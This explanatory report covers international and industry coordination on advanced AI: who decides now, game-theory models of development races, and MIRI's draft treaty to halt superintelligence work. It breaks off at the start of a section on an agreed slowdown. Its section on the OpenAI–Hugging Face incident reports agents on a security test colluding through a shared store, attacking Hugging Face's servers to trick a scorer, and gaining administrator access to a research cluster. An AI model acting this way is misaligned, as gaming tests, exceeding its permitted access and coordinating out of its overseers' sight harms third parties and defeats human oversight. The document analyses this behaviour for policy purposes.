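# Coordinating Decisions on Advanced AI Among Developers and States

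## What has to be decided about advanced AI, and who decides now

Coordination on advanced AI means that developers and governments decide together how to go about building AI that could exceed human ability. Several companies are trying to build the most advanced form, superintelligence, which would exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. As of December 2026, no law or treaty determines whether they may.

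The largest open decision is whether anyone should build superintelligence at all. If the answer is yes, or not yet, someone still has to decide how fast to go and which safeguards must come first, and someone needs the authority to stop a project that looks dangerous. These decisions affect one another. Requiring a three-month safety test also affects the speed of development, and a rule about when to stop is of little use if only the company running the project can invoke it.

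### Basic terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that build them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was a frontier model in July 2026. Newer models have since overtaken it, so a rule about "the frontier" applies to different systems every few months.

*Compute* is the processing power that developers use to train, test and run models. It is measured in chip-hours (a thousand chips running for a day make 24,000) or in total calculations. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses total calculations, with a threshold for the largest models of 10^25 in training. Compute matters to rule-makers because using more of it has reliably produced more capable models. Researchers call this relationship scaling laws, and it has held for over a decade, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential*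 in June 2026. He proposed mandatory outside testing for any model above a set amount of compute.

*Training* forms a model by using software to adjust billions of its internal numbers until its outputs improve. In one common stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. *Deployment* means putting the model to use, as when a customer asks a chatbot to draft a contract. Companies also train and test research models that customers never see.

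*Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then speed up the next round. A model that writes the software for training its own successor is an early form of it. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Code is only one part of AI research, and that share does not measure how much faster the research goes. But by September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build AI.

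### Who decides now

A few companies, most of them American, make most of the decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each choose what to train, how much compute to use, which tests to run and when to stop. Much therefore depends on each company's internal rules, which can be incomplete. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026), OpenAI promised clearer rules on who inside the company can stop a run or approve restarting it.

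Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are some months behind their American competitors. They publish many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them, and nobody can recall them once released. Axios reported that American companies and policymakers fear China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone. The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but neither has accepted a limit on what its developers may build.

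Governments have partial control over these decisions. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws that require frontier developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. These laws let outsiders see more of a project but not stop it. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that called for a voluntary arrangement in which a developer can give the government access to a model with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before outside partners receive it. The order expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing.

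Ten days later the administration went much further and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic complied by suspending both models entirely for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions at the end of June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The department kept the option of reimposing them, Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Sobhan also reported that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s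 New De Facto AI*, described federal practice as a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework behind it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

The White House "SI Force" has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US officials have used since September 2026 for AI in general, a much looser sense than the one above.) Congress also has several proposals before it, none of which is law. Three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of these, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before the release of any advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down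 a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

Most of the existing and proposed federal powers apply when a company wants to release a model or has already released it. Officials cannot use these powers on a model that the company keeps internal, and the event that most changed the debate in 2026 involved such a model.

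### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 computer security tasks. In each task, an AI agent (a model that works through a job by itself using software tools) received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". For 198 of the tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer.

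Three outside researchers later spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating what had happened. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many had an impossible task because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not yield the flag. On July 8, one of these agents left a request for help in a software store that all of them could reach, and others found it. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the store as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and some ran experiments that were likely to wreck their own task because the results would help the others.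 About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and the attack reached its production servers.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would reject any flag obtained without using the intended flaw. They went into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked so that they could trick it, and less to steal answers. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags at the start.

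The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. A few refused. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

People were slow to recognize what was happening. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know about the board or what it meant. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and had cut the agents off by July 13. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests on July 20. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

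METR's account has limits, and the investigators state most of them. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and had a say over its questions, which left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how the behaviour arose in training. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The figure of 1,200 agents is fairly reliable, since a plain text search of the records gives nearly the same number. The account of the agents' motives depends more on what the AI readers picked out. OpenAI also reported that the agents were preoccupied with the scorer, though its report drew partly on the same investigation.

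The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but it alarmed people because it went so far beyond earlier cases. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that a typical case of cheating six months earlier had involved a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. Cotra personally felt that the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover, one that would begin with agents taking control of the AI company itself. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what its developers intended) could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He added that less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

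Some of OpenAI's findings support a less alarming interpretation of the incident, which the company called a "warning shot". OpenAI ran the tests without the protections that surround its public products. When it later measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. The company also estimated that its current monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. On this evidence, the incident was a failure of containment at least as much as a sign of what the models will do in ordinary use, and better practice at one company might well have prevented it. There is still an argument for common rules, because OpenAI alone decided to run the tests without those protections and another company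 suffered some of the consequences.

### From the pause letter to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. No leading laboratory paused. Amodei still thinks the proposal made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, so the extra months would not have been useful. He considers this objection out of date now that models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks.

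Governments meanwhile held a series of summits. At Bletchley Park in England, in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration recognising that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define levels of risk beyond which they would not develop or deploy a model unless they could reduce the danger. The hosts of the Paris summit in February 2025 put much more emphasis on investment and adoption, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. The three summits had produced some shared language and voluntary company policies, but no common limit on development and no way to verify compliance with one.

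In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On June 4 it said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, and that each laboratory should be able to verify that its rivals had stopped. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, OpenAI had argued the day before that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, had to determine the rules.

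Both statements came before the attack on Hugging Face, so the incident did not start the change of mind among company leaders, but it did speed it up. A week after OpenAI disclosed its role, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked for government help in building the tools to slow down. Lawmakers cited the summer's events too. Gottheimer (2026) called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, and the sponsors of the state laws took up the subject in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Then, within nine hours on September 12, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

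People who accept that separate decisions are a problem disagree about the remedy, and others doubt that joint limits are the answer. Advocates of a treaty want states to halt or sharply slow work on superintelligence until there is good reason to think it safe. Amodei and others would slow down in stages, starting with companies and democratic governments and bringing in rival states as far as verification allows. Opponents of joint limits argue that a country is better off keeping its lead, deterring rivals from dangerous projects and helping society adapt. Others would have an international institution make the central decisions, with authority over the most advanced projects wherever they are.

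## Why separate choices can produce a race that nobody wants

The case for joint rules starts from a claim about incentives: developers that each act sensibly on their own can end up in a race that all of them would rather avoid. Social scientists call this a collective-action problem. For advanced AI, the argument has four steps:

1. Everyone shares the risk. If an AI system slips out of human control, the harm also reaches developers that were careful and people who build no AI at all.
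2. The leader keeps much of the gain. A company that is ahead attracts customers, investors and staff, and a state that is ahead may gain a military advantage.
3. Slowing down alone costs a lot and achieves little, because rivals carry on and most of the risk remains.
4. Each developer will therefore hold back only if it expects the others to do the same, and creating that expectation takes an agreement.

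According to Axios, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* acknowledged that competitive pressure keeps any single laboratory, including their own, from slowing down alone.

Critics object to the argument for different reasons. Some think a catastrophe is very unlikely, so they see little shared risk and regard a fast race as ordinary competition. Others doubt that the winner would gain so much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that advocates of racing overestimate the gains from winning, underestimate the danger and overlook that racing makes rivals more likely to race too. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) The essay *America First* questions whether restraint by one actor is futile. If only the United States can produce a frontier model, it could perhaps slow the frontier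 by itself, though estimates of its lead over China vary. Still others accept the whole explanation of the race but expect rivals to cheat on any agreement, so they conclude that winning is the safest course.

### An illustrative example

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to pace or to race. The numbers in this example are invented, and only their pattern matters. The developers compete for a prize worth 10. If they make the same choice, each gets 5. If only one races, the racer gets 9 and the other gets 1. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 95% if both pace, 80% if one races and 70% if both race. A catastrophe destroys the prize, and each developer also loses an amount L.

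A's expected payoff is its share of the prize times the chance of avoiding catastrophe, minus L times the chance of catastrophe. If both pace, the payoff is 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × L. Each cell in the tables lists A's payoff first.

With L = 10, a catastrophe is as bad as the whole prize is good:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4.25, 4.25 | −1.2, 5.2 |
| A races | 5.2, −1.2 | 0.5, 0.5 |

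If B paces, A gets 5.2 by racing and only 4.25 by pacing. If B races, A gets 0.5 by racing and loses 1.2 by pacing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 0.5 each when both could have had 4.25. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. A promise to pace would not help, since each side gains by breaking it, but a large enough penalty for racing would. With a fine of more than 0.95, neither developer would want to race if the other was pacing, and with a fine of more than 1.7, neither would want to race whatever the other did.

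With L = 20, the temptation to cheat disappears:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3.75, 3.75 | −3.2, 3.2 |
| A races | 3.2, −3.2 | −2.5, −2.5 |

Now A prefers to pace if B paces, and to race if B races. This is an *assurance game*, also called a stag hunt. Both developers would prefer that they both pace, but each needs enough confidence that the other will. Here A should pace if it thinks B is more than 56% likely to pace.

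With L = 30, pacing is best whatever the other developer does:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3.25, 3.25 | −5.2, 1.2 |
| A races | 1.2, −5.2 | −5.5, −5.5 |

Racing against a developer that paces adds 2.45 to the expected prize and 15 percentage points to the risk, so it is worthwhile only while L is below 2.45 ÷ 0.15, or about 16.3. Racing against a developer that also races adds 2.7 to the expected prize and 10 percentage points to the risk, so it is worthwhile only while L is below 2.7 ÷ 0.10, or 27.

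The prize and the probabilities are the same in all three tables, so what an agreement must provide depends only on L, how bad the developers think a catastrophe would be. If L is below 16.3, the agreement needs penalties. If L is between 16.3 and 27, it needs trustworthy information about what the other side is doing, and the confidence required falls from about 91% at L = 17 to 13% at L = 25. If L is above 27, each developer would pace without any agreement.

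The two developers may also disagree about the danger. If A puts L at 30 and B puts it at 10, A paces while B races, so B gets most of the prize. In that case, convincing B of the danger could do more good than inspecting its data centres.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

Axios called the AI race a "classic prisoner's dilemma", and much of the public debate takes that for granted. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) offers a formal version in which a state's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. By that measure, a state that pauses alone always becomes less secure. But the formula has no term for a catastrophe that strikes both sides, so it produces a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that leaders give that danger no weight compared with falling behind.

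*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, includes the risk of catastrophe in the payoffs. In its model, nobody gains or loses if nobody builds superintelligence. If one side builds it, that side either wins or brings doom on everyone. Building while the rival pauses is worthwhile only if the chance of doom is below W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm of doom. This threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. Above the threshold, the race is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to pause if the other does.

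The harm of losing to the rival does not appear in this formula, because a rival that has paused cannot win. An American official who fears a Chinese victory therefore has a strong reason to want proof that China has stopped, but no extra reason to cheat once China has stopped. One reader objected that some leaders may value winning very highly, for instance if they expect superintelligence to save them from ageing and death. If W is as large as D, the threshold rises to 50%.

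Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, studied two states that may differ in strength. Racing improves a state's odds of winning but creates a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, while pausing creates no such risk. Depending on the costs, both states pause on their own, both race, both would pause if they trusted each other, or the leader pauses while the other state races to overtake it.

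If two states are evenly matched, the winner takes all, and there is little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence, the formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. A mutual pause is harder to achieve when the states are unequal. If one state has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it prefers to pause, whatever its rival does, once that ratio reaches about 1.4. The laggard does not want to join the pause until the ratio reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses but the laggard keeps building, because the leader's pause gives it a better chance of winning.

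This model is more favorable to a moratorium than its title suggests. When both states "pause", one of them still wins the race to superintelligence, but does so safely, so the "pause" is closer to slow and careful development than to a ban. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, also argue that states increasingly see the danger, but much of their evidence consists of polls, open letters and summits from 2023 and 2024, and the 2025 Paris summit was evidence against their claim.

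The answer may also depend on the decision being made. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. That division is plausible, because a company could be glad to adopt a costly safety test if its rivals did too, and still want to train the next model before they do.

Some company leaders describe preferences that fit an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. These statements are only weak evidence of the leaders' preferences, since a company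 that intended to race would also benefit from making them.

### How much safety competitors give up

The example above allows only two choices, but real developers can cut corners by degrees. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early and influential model of this, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

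A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The reasoning is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. Safety therefore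 falls as enmity or the number of teams grows, and rises as skill matters more relative to risk-taking.

For μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
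| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity helps in every row. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites this result to argue that joint work on safety would also help by reducing hostility between laboratories. More teams usually make matters worse, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

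Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams have more reason to take risks when they know how capable they and their rivals are than when they don't. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to make up the difference by taking risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its safety margin.

Two features of the model limit how widely its conclusions apply. A team's loss from a disaster is capped at the value it places on building a successful AI, so the model cannot represent a team that thinks a catastrophe would be far worse than winning would be good. In the example above, that belief turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The teams also choose only once, so they cannot use what they learn to reward restraint or respond to cheating.

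### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) what would lead companies out of such a race. They defined cooperation as maintaining an acceptable investment in safety on the understanding that others will too, which leaves companies free to compete on everything else.

Their starting point is the calculation A made in the example. A company should cooperate if the expected payoff from doing so, given its estimate of what the other will do, is higher than the expected payoff from defecting. Five things push it that way:

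- *High trust*: it is more confident that the other will cooperate.
- *Shared upside*: mutual cooperation is worth more.
- *Low exposure*: cooperating alone costs less.
- *Low advantage*: exploiting the other's cooperation brings less.
- *Shared downside*: mutual defection is worse.

A small improvement in a developer's payoffs can greatly reduce the confidence it needs in its rival. In the table for L = 20, a developer that paces alone gets −3.2, and A needs 56% confidence in B. If some protection raised that payoff to −2.8, A would need only 35%. Customers who pay more for safer products lower exposure, and liability for accidents lowers the advantage of cutting corners.

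Drug companies also profit from being early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because pressure from regulators, courts and customers has raised the minimum level of safety. This pressure was weaker for AI, because customers could not judge how safe a system was and many of the people it might harm were not customers.

Trust and incentives also affect each other. A company that visibly relies on a rival gives the rival a reason to reciprocate, and a visible loss of trust can spread in the same way. Some races may therefore occur because each side overestimates how far their interests conflict. Better information about the other's intentions could end such a race, but would not help where their interests really do conflict.

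### Repeated moves, hidden progress and more players

Real developers make many decisions over years and can respond to one another. Askell and colleagues expect this to help, since early restraint builds trust and any developer that cheats risks retaliation. They add that very rapid progress could undo the benefit. Recursive self-improvement, for example, could put one company years ahead. The others might then never get to retaliate, and the race would again resemble a game played only once.

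*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or slow down AI development at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and the danger grows as the leading firm's AI gets further ahead of that knowledge. When the danger is low, permanent pacing is not stable and the firms race. When it is moderate, racing and pacing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. When the danger is high, a race in which neither firm ever slows down is not stable, because the leader gains by holding back for a while even if its rival never does.

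In the moderate case, a race can persist even though both firms dislike it. In one example, a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race earns 0.3396 per unit of its current profit, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing. That difference of under 2% is enough to keep the leader racing. If both firms instead expect restraint, the prospect of setting off a race deters cheating without any outside penalty.

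That threat works only if rivals notice the cheating in time. Companies have internal models that rivals cannot see, so a firm that races in secret can build a lead before anyone responds. At moderate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if the delay between developing a model and revealing it is short enough. Outside evaluators who follow a company's internal progress could shorten that delay. In the theoretical model, pacing also needs to start early, because once AI has advanced too far ahead of safety, the leader prefers to keep racing.

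Fudenberg and Koh's model seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information about rivals raises the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that learns about its rivals can only adjust how much risk it takes. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also respond to what they see, so the same information discourages cheating.

Transparency does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm cannot restart once it stops, and that it cannot be sure whether its rival is sensible or will never stop. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster, even if both are sensible. With somewhat more trust, they might stop together. Faster detection can then make matters worse up to a point, because each firm loses little by continuing until it has seen the other stop. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection is faster still.

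Both of these models assume that the firms know how dangerous the technology is, but nobody does. Ordinary investment theory suggests waiting when so much is uncertain, yet the United States and China have accelerated. Tan's *The Suicide Region* explains this as a preemption game, in which each side moves early for fear that the other will move first. Roussel and colleagues found that doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive, because racing is less certain to bring victory. They did not model states that disagree about the danger, the situation that left the cautious developer worst off in the example above.

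*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a game in which players can see the score. In each round, two companies choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development moves a company ahead one and a half times as fast and always earns more points in that round, but it adds to the risk of losing everything at the end. Two companies that always choose safe development can expect 59 points each. Two that always choose unsafe development can expect 68 each before accounting for the risk of losing them, so both do better by choosing safety once that risk exceeds about 13%. Even so, falling behind drove players to unsafe choices.

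*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with language models, which followed more extreme strategies than people did. In both studies, a reckless company risks only its own winnings, so the results provide some evidence about how falling behind influences players' choices, but little about how players treat a danger they impose on others.

Most formal work considers two players, but several companies are building frontier AI. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that as more firms enter a race, each shifts resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so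 it may as well try to win.

The same model weakens the claim that one company's restraint achieves nothing. If a firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its rivals feel less pressure and slow down somewhat too, which can leave all of them better off. But it is hard to make such a commitment convincing. A common rule would commit every firm at once, and Bueno de Mesquita suggests this is one reason companies in the race might sincerely ask for regulation.

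## The case for a treaty to halt or sharply slow work on superintelligence

The most demanding common rule proposed is a treaty to halt or drastically slow work on superintelligence. Its supporters believe that learning to build superintelligence safely may take many years, that no country is far enough ahead to slow down for that long on its own, and that the world might not survive a mistake.

### Why a national pause would be too short

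The fullest version of the argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence since the 2000s. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) begin by pointing out that nobody writes a model's goals by hand, and that nobody can look at the numbers produced by training and tell how the model will act in an unfamiliar situation. Developers still cannot reliably stop their models from cheating on tasks, lying to users or giving forbidden answers to people who phrase a request cleverly. Scher and colleagues consider these the easy problems and expect the hard ones to appear only when models are so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

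Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures. Supporters of a treaty argue that this would not work for superintelligence, because the first serious failure might leave humanity extinct or permanently unable to control its future. Alignment (making an AI's behaviour match what its developers intend) would therefore have to work the first time.

Nobody knows how long that problem would take to solve, so Scher and colleagues want a treaty that could last for decades. They write that a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk but might still be too short. Relying on a national lead would give far less time. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped while other countries continued, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures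 Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, likewise argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 1, 2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

Several AI companies hope to solve alignment sooner by having AI do the research. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would work in time. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and systems strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. This objection is plausible but unproven, since some systems could be strong enough to solve the problem without yet being dangerous.

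Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, because regulators of nuclear power and other industries insist on precautions against much smaller risks. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These are opinions, and nobody has a way to measure the risk itself. In the earlier example of two developers, people who hold this view would give so much weight to the harm from a catastrophe that they would slow down regardless of what their rivals did. They need a treaty because their rivals give that harm less weight. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to stop.

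### Plan S, the draft treaty

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a simpler treaty in November 2023. Its main provision was a global cap on the compute used to develop any one AI system. MIRI's draft of November 2025, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, keeps a cap of this kind and adds rules to stop developers from evading it. The draft has fifteen articles, many modelled on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

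In Article I, each party promises not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. Because nobody knows which step would be fatal, the promise also covers activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence. Article II defines superintelligence more narrowly than usual, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

Article III puts an Executive Council in charge. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, each with a veto. A technical body under the Council would run the treaty from day to day. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, could accept the rules without signing, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

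Article IV limits training by the total number of calculations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or oversight |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Only with approved methods and the written consent of American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

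The upper limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold for the largest models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 calculations, so the treaty would have forbidden it. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit. People could keep using those models but could not improve them much.

Articles V to VII deal with chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, while inspectors checked that nobody was training a forbidden model. The 16-chip threshold is based on the treaty's training limits. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 calculations and two years to perform 10^24, so a small hidden cluster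 would be a poor way to break the rules. The treaty would also track new chips from the factory, and the Council could limit how many the world makes each year. Otherwise a country could stockpile chips before leaving the treaty, which would shorten its breakout time, the time it would need to build something dangerous before others could stop it.

The research restrictions in Article VIII are the most unusual part of the treaty. They cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and advances in AI chips. Parties could not fund, teach or publish research that the technical body had prohibited. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not make AI more capable in general.

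Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on compute alone would not last. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 calculations today would take about 4 × 10^23 in five years, which is below the treaty's upper limit. After eight and a half years it would take less than 10^22, which the 16 chips that anyone could own without inspection could do in a week. The estimate dates from 2024, before AI did much AI research, so the rate may now be higher.

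Access to AI chips is the main reward for signing. Parties could own and make chips under supervision, but by default they would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside the treaty, which would then find it very hard to obtain either. Article XII lets any party act against a state or group that is trying to build superintelligence, even if that state never signed or has lawfully withdrawn. Except in emergencies, sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council would come first. Cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres would be the last resort, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but acknowledge that precedents show only that states are willing to take such measures, not that the measures work.

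Governments would not have to accept all this at once. Scher and colleagues sketch six stages as one possible path:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to strike first with AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin to track chips.
2. They set up secure channels between officials, exchange yearly confidential reports on their most consequential systems and announce large training runs in advance.
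3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. The world works on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. It builds superintelligence safely.

The present talks between the two governments are at best the start of this path. Lifland would begin more abruptly, by having the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

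Scher and colleagues concede that Plan S would have serious drawbacks. The world would give up benefits from more capable AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and companies and investors would lose money. Inspections might expose military and commercial secrets, and an authoritarian government could exploit some of the treaty's powers. Because the plan would leave existing chips intact, a country that broke the treaty might advance quickly. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, such a country might need a decade or more to catch up, but everyone would lose the AI services that run on those chips.

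The draft is also out of date in an important respect. It restricts training but lets existing models run, because the models of August 2025 were not obviously able to speed up AI research much. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could do this, a treaty would also have to control what people used them for, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. Now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, a treaty would probably need those controls.

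### Plan A, an agreed slowdown

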